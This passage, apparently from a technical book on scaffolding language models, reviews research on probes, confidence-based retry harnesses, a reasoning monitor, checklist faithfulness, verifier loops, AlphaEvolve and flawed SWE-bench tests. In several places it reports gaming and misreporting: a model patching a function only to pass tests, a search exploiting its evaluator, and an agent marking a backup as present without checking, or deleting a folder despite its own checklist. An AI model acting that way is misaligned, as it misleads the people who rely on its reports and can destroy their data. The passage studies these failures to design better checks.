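Other studies of steering disagree. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that moving activations along a probe's direction corrected no false answers in seven small models, at six strengths each. The probe may have tracked something that accompanies false answers without causing them, or a change at one layer and one position may have been too crude. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports that probe-guided steering corrected some errors, and that its benefit grew with further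 training. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found that probes usually read signals best from a layer's overall state, while steering worked mainly through the output of one component within the layer. Steering may therefore fail at the place where a probe reads the signal best, and a developer has to test it separately on each model.

### Detecting a planted error without predicting failure

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested probes on arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or using the wrong unit, and let the model continue. The comparison was cleaner than in the clinical study because each altered problem had an unaltered version.

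In all five model set-ups, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 even for error types absent from the probe's training data. The models almost never expressed doubt in their text, and in the four set-ups without extended reasoning they never did so in 258 problems each. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave only extreme values, and answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often.

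But the probe could not predict whether the planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47–0.53, about chance). This may be because the training labels marked the presence of an error, not its consequences. A probe trained on failures might do better. The estimate is also rough, because without extended reasoning the models solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems, which left few right answers for an error to spoil. Still, a developer who saw only the detection score would greatly overestimate how useful this monitor is.

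### From an alarm to a repair

Goel and colleagues also tried three responses to the probe's alarm. The scaffold could tell the model to recheck its work, have it redo the previous step, or sample four continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a still smaller model, on 65 problems with planted errors. "Rescued" means a wrong final answer became right, and "broken" means a right one became wrong.

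| Planted error | Problems | Redo the previous step | Pick among four continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 rescued, 1 broken | 0 rescued, 0 broken |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 5 rescued, 4 broken | 1 rescued, 0 broken |
| Off by one | 13 | 4 rescued, 5 broken | 2 rescued, 0 broken |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 2 rescued, 4 broken | 0 rescued, 1 broken |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 rescued, 2 broken | 1 rescued, 0 broken |
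| All | 65 | 21 rescued, 16 broken | 4 rescued, 1 broken |

Telling the model to recheck changed none of these outcomes. Redoing the step corrected the most wrong answers but made nearly as many correct ones wrong. Picking among continuations was safer, correcting four answers and spoiling none on Llama-3.1-8B, but it took roughly ten times as much compute.

Repairing an answer requires knowing which step is wrong and what should replace it, but the probe detects only that the problem contains an error. Even knowing the type of error would be useful, because redoing the step helped with wrong units and hurt with wrong percentages, although the groups are too small to base a policy on. After the model redid the step, the share of altered problems that the probe flagged fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, with no matching gain in right answers, so a drop in flagged problems doesn't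 prove that a repair worked.

A scaffold only has to detect a problem to withhold an answer or pass it to a person. A probe is therefore more useful when the scaffold has a safe fallback like these than when the scaffold has to produce a right answer on its own.

### Verdicts that the model states but doesn't use

Sometimes a model gives the right verdict when asked, so no probe is needed. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026), models play a game in which one of two options earns a point each round and a source reports the result. After round 4, the other option may start earning the point, and the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt also gives the verified result of one later round, which is enough to show whether the source is lying. When asked about a lying source, Qwen2.5-72B said it was lying every time, and two other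 large models did so at least 93% of the time.

In a separate prompt with the same history, Nik Khah asked which of two new options paid. This is easy when the source always lies, because the right choice is the option it reported as losing. But the two Qwen models followed the source's report about 80% of the time or more, even in games where they had correctly called it a liar. Llama-3.1-70B acted on its own verdict in 37% to 44% of cases. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models moved towards a predictor's suggested answer even when told in the prompt that the predictor was never right.

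The models in Nik Khah's game had to reply with a single letter, so they might connect the two questions if they could write out their reasoning. A scaffold could also make the connection by asking whether the source is lying and, if the model says yes, reversing the report in code. But Qwen2.5-72B also called an honest source a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. If 5% of sources lie and the payouts never change, a program that ignored the model's verdicts, as the model itself does, and believed every report would be right 95% of the time. A program that reversed the report whenever the model called the source a liar would be right only about 64% of the time (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.62).

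*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar split in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When asked to review a single claim about customer retention, the models nearly always noticed that its margin of error was impossibly small. But when they then had to make their own estimate from a workplace chat in which three other sources disagreed with the claim, the impossible figure swayed them about as much as a valid one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the figure in 29% of its reasoning texts on this topic, but still endorsed the source in about half of those.

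The internal signal largely disappeared as well. In two open models, probes separated valid from impossible statistics with an average score of about 0.87 when the claim stood alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the group chat (0.5 is chance). A probe that works on tidy test prompts can therefore fail on the real task because the signal it detects is mostly absent there.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models exactly which statistical flaws to look for, and conclude that this produced blanket scepticism. Their figures for the strongest models are somewhat better than that conclusion suggests. Opus 4.5 became more selective, although it also relied less on good evidence. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate, the instruction lowered its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39 and on valid ones by 0.18.

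Acting on a model's verdicts helps only if the verdicts are good. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their sources before changing their views. The changes correlated at only 0.09 with the sources' actual reliability, but at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models did use their ratings to some extent, so poor ratings were a large part of the problem. A scaffold that enforced those ratings would make the models follow the mistaken ones too.

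### A controller that acts on the model's confidence

A model's confidence is a more general signal than its verdict on a source. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a scaffold without access to the model's uncertainty is "flying blind", because it has to guess from the type of question when the model needs help. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found that nine models' confidence ratings were related to whether they answered correctly, but that the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. They built a scaffold, which they call a metacognitive harness, to make that decision for the model:

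1. Before solving a problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to know how to solve it.
2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier takes both ratings and decides whether to trust the answer or try again. Cao and colleagues trained it separately for each model on 100 problems with known answers.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, its confidence in them and the reasons for that confidence. It doesn't see its earlier reasoning, which might lead it back to the same mistake.
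5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model compares their reasoning and selects one answer, without seeing the confidence ratings.

With this harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. It made 2.4 attempts per question on average, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and letting a model combine them cost $1.42 per question and reached 53.7%.

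Nearly all the benefit came from questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence questions and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. About a third of the high-confidence answers were initially wrong, and a controller that relies on confidence would not retry them.

The ratings are also little help in choosing among attempts at the same question, though they can show that a question needs more work. Their typical spread was 0.27 across questions but only 0.05 across attempts at one question, which is why the last step hides them.

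It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the confidence ratings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full harness scored 47.0%, while assigning the same number of retries at random scored 45.7%. The margin of error for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%, so this test can't distinguish the two methods. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all of Cao and colleagues' tests for usable confidence ratings. Gemini 3 Flash ranked its right answers above its wrong ones fairly well, but its ratings matched its actual accuracy poorly. A fitted controller can partly correct for that mismatch, but it can't do much for a model whose ratings are close to random.

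### Monitoring while the model reasons

The harness waits for a complete answer, which can take a reasoning model tens of thousands of tokens. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the working text as the model writes it. Its monitor is Jev, a fast decision model of the kind Roitman calls System 1. Jev takes a text and a statement about that text, and returns the probability that the statement is true.

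The statements describe behaviour that is visible in the text. One says that the reasoning has reached an answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific concern. Another says that the reasoning has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to produce a definite answer. About every 256 tokens, the scaffold pauses the model at a line break, asks Jev for the probability p, and updates a running score S:

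S ← max(0, S + ln(p / (1 − p)))

A probability of 0.8 adds 1.39 to the score S and a probability of 0.3 subtracts 0.85, so later readings soon offset a single mistaken one. When S first rises above zero, the scaffold inserts a reminder for the model to consider whether its current work is useful, and resets S to zero. If S then reaches a threshold h, the scaffold ends the reasoning and makes the model either answer or state that the question can't be answered.

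Qian and colleagues set the threshold h on practice questions by counting how many correct outcomes the takeovers spoiled. For Qwen3-8B, they chose 0.25 for needless rechecking, so a single reading of 0.57 after the reminder triggers a takeover. They chose 4 for unanswerable questions, which requires three readings of 0.8 in a row. The score treats each reading as separate evidence, even though successive readings cover much of the same text. It therefore overstates how much Jev has learned, and the threshold has to compensate.

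On answerable questions, SOMA cut the text that Qwen3-8B generated by 36%, while accuracy went from 91.0% to 91.3%. A second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, generated 16% less text and also kept its accuracy. On unanswerable questions, the share that Qwen3-8B correctly declined rose from 70.5% to 87.2%. Qwen3-8B also declined 8.0% of answerable questions, up from 2.4%.

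Reminders alone did little for unanswerable questions. In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B declined 72% of them without SOMA, 74% with reminders only, and 92% when the scaffold could also take over. In one case, the model immediately detected that a formula lacked its last term, but without SOMA it continued for 6,148 tokens and answered based on an assumption. With SOMA, which only had to stop it from continuing, the model declined after 1,392 tokens.

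Such cases suit this kind of control because declining is the right response and the scaffold can impose it without knowing any mathematics. Qian and colleagues tested only two models, both with 8 billion parameters, and the savings they report don't account for the cost and delay of calling Jev. Jev reads only the working text, so it can't catch a model that overlooks the missing information and never mentions it.

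## Checklists and required intermediate steps

A monitor that reads a model's working text can act only on what the text contains, but a checklist can make the model write down more. If the scaffold requires an entry for "Does the problem give all the necessary information?", the model has to write yes or no before it answers. A person can then correct the entry, or a program can act on it. Developers use grading rubrics, lists of sub-questions, database queries and step-by-step traces in the same way.

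With a followed checklist, the model fills in the items and then writes the result itself, and the developer trusts the result to match the items. With an executed checklist, the model fills in the items and a program computes the result from them. Suppose a shop's assistant must check three conditions before granting a refund, and it marks one as unmet. With a followed checklist, the assistant can still write "refund approved", whereas a program that computes the decision from the marks will refuse the refund. The program's decision may still be wrong if the assistant marked a condition incorrectly.

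### What surgical checklists achieved

Checklists owe much of their reputation to surgery. In 2007 and 2008, the World Health Organization tested a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team goes through the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity, for example, and count the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

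Ontario later made its hospitals report publicly how often they used such a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at 101 hospitals, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after. Each period included more than 100,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but one as large as the pilot's is unlikely.

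One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations at first and in at least 98% after June 2010. A news report that covered both the study and an editorial on it by Lucian Leape of Harvard was headed *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell there only among patients whose checklists were complete, though Urbach and colleagues attribute much of this to selection. For example, a team may well skip the form when a patient is already dying.

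*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) also found that staff at a children's hospital often failed to carry out individual items. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) describes checklist use as often low in frequency and quality, which probably limits the benefit.

Adherence can't be the whole explanation, because teams in the successful pilot also skipped steps. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and teams took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after. At one hospital, the figure was 94% in both periods, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so better adherence to the six measures can't explain the drop. It may have come from the team briefings that the checklist also required, or from staff working more carefully because they knew about the study.

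The improvement in antibiotic use has a clearer explanation. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, and three hospitals had to start giving them in the operating room to avoid frequent delays on the wards. This is indirect control of the kind Holroyd and Kelly recommend for bias, since it changes the surroundings and doesn't rely on memory.

The main lesson from Ontario for language models is that a completed checklist is weak evidence that anyone did the work. A model can produce a row of ticks as easily as any other text. It also usually fills in its checklist alone, whereas a nurse or an anaesthetist can object when a surgeon misreads an item aloud.

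### A rubric with one changed mark

Suppose a teacher has a model grade answers to the question "Is 91 prime? Explain." The rubric has four items worth two points each:

1. The student says that 91 is not prime.
2. The student gives the factors 7 and 13.
3. The student shows that 7 × 13 = 91.
4. The student says what a prime number is.

If c_i is 1 when item i is true and 0 when it is false, the grade is

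S = 2(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)

The model marks all four items true and writes a grade of 8. The teacher then notices that the student never said what a prime number is, so she changes the fourth mark to false. The grade should now be 2 × 3 = 6. A program that computes the grade from the marks will return 6. If the model rewrites the grade from the edited rubric, it may write 6 or repeat 8.

You can't tell from the first grade of 8 which of these will happen. The model may have added up the marks, or it may have judged the answer to be worth 8 as a whole and then filled in a rubric to match. The text is the same in both cases until someone edits the rubric.

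### Testing whether the answer follows the checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited the intermediate steps of 12 open models on four benchmarks. In each benchmark, a fixed rule turns the intermediate step into an answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer.

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate step | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Rubric of 6–8 true/false items | Flip items | 1,233 |
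| AVeriTeC | Decide whether a claim is supported or refuted | Yes/no answers to 1–7 sub-questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | Decide whether a table supports a statement | Query that a program can run on the table | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short program returns | Trace of the program's variables, line by line | Change a variable's value | 788 |

The test has four steps:

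1. The model reads the task and writes the intermediate step and its answer.
2. If the step is right, the researchers introduce an error. If it is wrong, they replace it with the correct version.
3. They place the edited step at the start of the model's reply, followed by a label such as "Final grade:", and the model continues from there. The original task stays in the prompt.
4. A program works out which answer the edited step implies and compares it with the model's new answer.

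In one RiceChem case, Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When Somov and colleagues changed one of those marks to false, it gave a 6, as it should. In another case, it marked four items true but gave a 6. (The researchers say that rubric supports a 6, but they seem to have miscounted.) When they replaced the rubric with the correct one, which had two true items, the model gave a 2.

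They use two measures of faithfulness, meaning how closely the answer depends on the intermediate step. Let m_i be the model's intermediate step in case i, y_i its answer, and C(m_i) the answer that the fixed rule derives from the step. An asterisk marks the values after the edit, N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In-distribution faithfulness is the share of cases in which the answer fits the model's own unedited step:

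F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m_i) = y_i]

Strong faithfulness is the share in which the answer fits both before and after the edit:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m_i) = y_i and C(m_i*) = y_i*]

In the teacher's example, a model that writes 8 and then 6 passes both measures, while one that writes 8 both times passes only the first. A model that starts with 7 fails both, whatever it writes later. The difference between the measures is therefore the share of all cases in which the model's output matched its own checklist but no longer matched after someone changed the checklist.

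### How often the answers changed correctly

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. Averaging the published scores of all 12 models gives almost the same result, shown here in per cent. The last two columns use unrounded figures.

| Benchmark | Fits before edit | Fits before and after | Gap in points | Share of initial fits that survive the edit |
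|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 46 | 18 | 72 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 46 | 24 | 65 |
| TabFact | 29 | 22 | 7 | 75 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 23 | 24 | 49 |

The small gap on TabFact is misleading because only 29% of the models' first answers matched what their own queries would return, so few answers could stop matching. After the edit, a quarter of those no longer matched, which is nearly as bad as on RiceChem.

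The models did respond to the edits. On RiceChem, 58% of the grades matched the edited rubric, including some that hadn't matched the original one. Random guesses would rarely match, since there were up to nine possible grades. The evidence is weaker on AVeriTeC, where 55% of the verdicts matched the edited answers, but random guesses between the two verdicts would match half the time. Somov and colleagues conclude that models treat these intermediate steps as influential context but don't reliably base their answers on them.

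Models also tended to follow edits that introduced errors more often than edits that removed them. This is a drawback for teachers, who edit a rubric to correct it. The type of edit may not fully explain the difference, though, because the researchers could correct a checklist only where the model had got it wrong, and those cases are probably harder.

### Difficult sums and direct answers

Somov and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The model may try to use the checklist but fail to work out the result, or it may bypass the checklist and answer directly from the original task.

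RiceChem fits the first explanation best. A model can't easily guess an exact grade from a student's answer, so it needs the rubric. Counting the true items is hard for a small model that has to write the total immediately. Larger models should count better, and they did follow the rubric more often.

CRUXEval fits the second. In one example, a program adds 1 to x, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. With x = 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the program returns 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7, which implies an answer of 14. But the code and the value of x were still in the prompt, so a model good at code could ignore the trace and compute 8 directly. The results for the Qwen3 models suggest that the larger ones often did something like this.

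| Model | RiceChem: fits edited rubric | RiceChem: gap | CRUXEval: fits edited trace | CRUXEval: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26 | 27 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74 | 24 | 22 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71 | 11 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 86 | 10 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 13 | 17 | 58 |

The largest of the 12 models was the best at predicting what the programs return, with 71% correct, but its answers fitted the edited trace in only 17% of cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to steer through its checklist. On AVeriTeC, models could also ignore the checklist and still do well, since they reached the right verdict 82% of the time without one.

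A further test could separate the two explanations by showing the model only the edited checklist, without the original task. If the model then gave the answer the checklist implies, it could do the computation and must have been bypassing the checklist before. Developers could use the same setup in a product, with one call filling in the rubric and a second call assigning the grade from the rubric alone.

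The results come from open models that were not the strongest available in 2026. Somov and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the models couldn't write out a running total before giving the grade. Reasoning would probably help the models count, but it would also give them more room to solve the task again from the original input, and they might then override the checklist more often.

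### Telling the model to trust the checklist

A model that ignores an edited checklist may be acting sensibly. When the researchers introduced an error into the checklist, it contradicted the original task, which was right. The standard prompt gave no hint that anyone might edit the checklist, so the model had no reason to follow it over the task.

Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. The first warned that someone might have altered the checklist and told the model to follow the checklist over the task where the two conflicted. The second called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that only compliance with the checklist counted. Averaged over the 12 models, the second prompt raised strong faithfulness from 46% to 48% on RiceChem and from 46% to 51% on AVeriTeC. Results for individual models varied widely. Qwen3-8B improved from 52% to 63% on RiceChem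 but dropped from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC and stayed at 30% on CRUXEval.

Some of the bigger models improved by more than these averages. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-32B rose from 50% to 76%, Qwen3-14B from 46% to 65% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. On RiceChem, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 70% to 86%. Stronger instructions may therefore be worth trying with a large model.

Stronger prompts can also make the answers worse. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on unedited AVeriTeC cases fell from 72% to 58% under the strongest prompt, presumably because it followed its own faulty sub-answers more closely. The largest Qwen3 model scored 0% in the same test. The question has only two possible answers, so the 0% probably reflects replies in the wrong format rather than wrong judgements. Somov and colleagues also report that fine-tuning increased faithfulness more than prompting did on some benchmarks.

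### Letting a program compute the result

In another experiment, Somov and colleagues had a program perform the final step instead of the model. For the rubric, the model had to call a tool and pass it the marks as a list, such as true, true, true, false. The program then computed the grade, which counted as the model's answer. For TabFact, the model passed on its query, and the program ran it.

With the tool, the gap shrank to below 3 points in most combinations of the eight models and the benchmarks. On AVeriTeC, it was at most 3 points for every model. On RiceChem, Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon 3 3B a gap of 18, apparently because these small models had trouble writing the list correctly. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the gaps without the tool are larger in this experiment than in the main results for the same models.

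Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational, but the tool result can't establish this. The tool does the computation and also stops the model from writing its own answer, so it would close the gap whether the cause was computation or bypassing. In discussing CRUXEval, they attribute the model's failures to bypassing.

Developers can use a program without settling this question. They can also remove the remaining weak point, the step where the model copies its marks into the tool call. If a schema forces the checklist into fixed true/false fields, the scaffold can read the marks directly and compute the score without the model. The teacher's corrected rubric then produces a 6 every time.

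### When the checklist itself is wrong

When a program computes the result from a checklist's marks, the result always matches the marks, but any errors in the marks carry over. In the RiceChem case where Qwen3-8B marked four items true and gave a 6, the correct grade was 2. A program would have returned 4, which is closer but still wrong.

Somov and colleagues also report how often the final answers were right without any edits, and the table gives the average percentages. The first column leaves out the largest model, and CRUXEval has no figure for answers without a trace.

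| Benchmark | No intermediate step | Model writes the result | Program computes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| AVeriTeC | 82 | 59 | 50 |
| TabFact | 41 | 49 | 28 |
| CRUXEval | – | 40 | 30 |

In chemistry grading, having models fill in a rubric made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did having a program compute the grade from the rubric. When the models wrote the grades themselves, 37% didn't match their own rubrics. But the program corrected few of the wrong grades, so the models must mostly have marked the items wrongly rather than miscounted them. A teacher who wants better grades from such a model has to improve its judgement of each item or check the marks herself.

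On the other three benchmarks, using a program lowered accuracy, probably because a model that writes its own answer can ignore a faulty query or trace and still be right, while a program can't. Some tool calls may also have failed because of their format. AVeriTeC is the most discouraging case because the checklist lowered accuracy even without a program. Among the 11 models with figures for both conditions, average accuracy fell from 82% without a checklist to 61% with one.

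A program should therefore compute the result when the developer has good reason to trust the marks, for example because an expert has corrected them, or when the same rule has to apply to everyone, as with the refund. If the marks come from a weak model and nobody reviews them, forcing the result to match them can make it worse. The scaffold could instead compute the result, compare it with the model's own answer, and send disagreements to a person. At the rates in the chemistry test, that person would have to review more than a third of the grades, so the developer should first measure how well disagreement predicts a wrong grade.

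### Checklists in an agent's instructions

The same choice arises when a developer writes a checklist into an agent's instructions. For example, the coding agent that was about to delete the folder with the only copy of a year's measurements might have instructions to list the folder's contents, confirm that a backup exists, and confirm that the user meant this folder, all before it deletes anything.

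If the agent is only told to follow the list, it can fail in two ways. It can write "backup: no" and delete the folder anyway, much as the models repeated a grade that no longer fitted the rubric. Or it can write "backup: yes" without looking. The scaffold can prevent the first failure by executing the list itself and running the delete command only if all three entries are "yes". This doesn't prevent the second failure and may even encourage it, since any other entry blocks the task. Ontario's hospitals had a similar incentive once the province published their compliance figures.

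The scaffold can check some items itself. A program can search the backup system for the folder and fill in the second entry, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's report. It can also list the folder's contents. But no program can look up whether the user meant this folder, so the scaffold has to ask her. It should show her the folder's contents with the question so that she has a reason to stop and read.

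## Testing outputs with tools, programs and proofs

A program can search the backup system to check whether a folder is there, which the agent's text alone cannot establish. Developers can test whole outputs in the same way, by running code, looking up a claim, simulating a plan or checking a proof. If the output fails, the scaffold can report the failure to the model and prompt it to try again.

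### The generate-and-test loop

Suppose a user asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime. The model's first version calls a number prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if none of these divides it. The loop then works as follows:

1. The model writes a candidate, here the function.
2. The scaffold runs it on inputs with known answers, such as 7, 9 and 91.
3. If all the results are right, the scaffold accepts the function and stops.
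4. If a result is wrong, the scaffold adds the failure message to the prompt (here, that the function returned "prime" for 91) and asks for a new version.
5. After a fixed number of failures, the scaffold gives up and withholds the answer or passes the task to a person.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call the scaffold a "harness" and describe a similar loop of reasoning, acting and observing that runs without a person guiding each step.

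The failure message gives the model information it doesn't have when it just reviews its own answer. But the model may make a repair that only satisfies the test, such as adding 7 to its list of divisors. With 7 added, the function passes all three tests and is right for every number from 2 to 120, but it calls 121 (11 × 11) prime. A developer can guard against this by using some tests for feedback and keeping others back for the final check.

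### How retries multiply a verifier's mistakes

If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has probability p = 0.2 of being correct, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Using a perfect verifier to select a correct attempt would therefore raise accuracy from 20% to about 89%.

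Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / [p + (1 − p)f]

If f is 5%, this comes to 0.2 / 0.24, or about 83%. On a harder task, where only 1% of attempts are right, it drops to about 17% with the same verifier. The table shows the percentage of loop runs that end in each outcome.

| Right per attempt | Wrong answers accepted | Attempts | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with no answer |
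|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 89.3 | 0 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 78.0 | 15.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9.6 | 0 | 90.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7.7 | 38.1 | 54.2 |

Each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to get past the verifier. On the easier task, ten attempts raise the share of runs that end in a wrong answer from 4% to almost 16%. On the harder task, the loop delivers a wrong answer five times as often as a right one, and more attempts don't change that ratio. For 90% of accepted answers to be right on the harder task, the verifier could accept only about 1 in 900 wrong answers.

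Real loops differ from this calculation in two ways. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so ten attempts usually help less than ten independent ones would. A verifier's errors are also rarely random. If no test uses a number above 120, the faulty prime function will pass every time, and the loop ends as soon as the model produces any faulty program that the tests miss.

### What a pass establishes

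Developers use four main kinds of tool to test outputs, and a pass means something different with each.

| Tool | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Retrieving sources | A document agrees with the statement | Whether the document is right and up to date |
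| Symbolic planner or plan validator | The plan reaches the stated goal in a formal description of the task | Whether the description fits the world and the goal is complete |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its readers think |

Running code can sometimes settle a question completely. If a program multiplies 7 by 13 and gets 91, then 91 is not prime. But passing tests cannot prove that a function for identifying primes is always correct, because it has to work for infinitely many numbers.

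Retrieval gives the weakest assurance of the four. A hospital's scaffold that compares a letter with the patient's file can catch a dose the model miscopied, but not one a nurse entered wrongly in the file. If the model also chooses the search terms, it may retrieve only documents that agree with what it has already written.

A symbolic planner needs a formal description of the starting situation, the goal, and the possible actions, including what each action requires and changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A plan validator only simulates an existing plan. If the goal is a project folder without old subfolders, a plan that deletes the only copy of a year's measurements is valid unless the goal also requires keeping the measurements.

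### Planning with an external validator

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for pairing language models with validators. It proposes that a model suggest plans while external programs check them and return the errors. In Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems by itself and 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a validator. With misleading words in place of the action names and the puzzle's logic unchanged, the same loop solved only about 10%. This makes sense, since even a perfect validator can't help much if the model almost never proposes a correct plan.

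The details of a verifier's feedback may matter less than its verdict on whether an answer is correct. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that just asking the model again until a sound verifier accepted its answer kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback.

The claim that language models can't plan now looks wrong, at least for puzzles of this size. Later in 2024, the same group reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved nearly 98% of the standard Blocks World problems without a validator, and about 53% of those with misleading names. It did much worse on longer problems, but much stronger models have appeared since. A validator is still worth using where a bad plan would do serious harm, because a model's high average score doesn't show that a particular plan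 is valid. Simulating the plan does show this, but only for the task as the simulation describes it.

### Searching for a high score

A verifier can also return a score, which lets a scaffold search for better outputs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The scaffold gives Google's Gemini models some of the best programs so far and prompts them for changes. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the scaffold uses the good ones in the next round. The search can work even if most of the changes are bad, because the scaffold discards programs that score badly.

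One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needs 49. Such a result is well suited to automatic evaluation because a program can multiply out the formulas and confirm that they give the right product for all matrices.

Other problems are harder to score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited the evaluator. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, the search may find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps the highest scores also keeps outputs whose scores are too high by mistake, and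 longer searches find more of them.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Software developers write tests to check a particular change, and these tests are often unreliable for grading other people's solutions. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of a fault and has to change the code to fix it. Its solution counts only if it passes both the tests that check the repair and the tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. The model doesn't see either set of tests.

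OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
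- In 18.8%, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. One description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% have various other problems.

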